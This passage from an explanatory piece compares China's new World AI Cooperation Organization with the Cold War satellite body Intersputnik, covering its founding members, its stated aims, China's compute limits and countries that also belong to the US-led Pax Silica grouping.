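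China's organisation looks more like Intersputnik, at least on paper. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include Russia, Laos and Kazakhstan, which have all belonged to Intersputnik, as well as Pakistan and Indonesia. The headquarters is in Shanghai, China's largest city, and the agreement refers to joint contribution and shared benefit. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the "Global South", much as Moscow had offered equal votes to countries that disliked American control.

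It began with more diplomatic support than Intersputnik ever had. Twenty-nine states signed at once, compared with nine in 1971. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

WAICO's announced purposes are cooperation, governance and wider access to AI, not running a shared system as Intersputnik did. It would resemble Intersputnik more closely if China used it to provide members with models and computing power. China already publishes many models, but supplying computing power would be much harder, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much of it for AI as Nvidia in 2026.

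A country can belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO, as Kazakhstan does, just as Algeria and Vietnam once used both Intelsat and Intersputnik. Dual membership is easy for a government while the groupings mainly issue declarations and coordinate policy. It would become harder if Pax Silica made access to American chips depend on refusing Chinese models, or if China asked WAICO's members to adopt Chinese technical standards.
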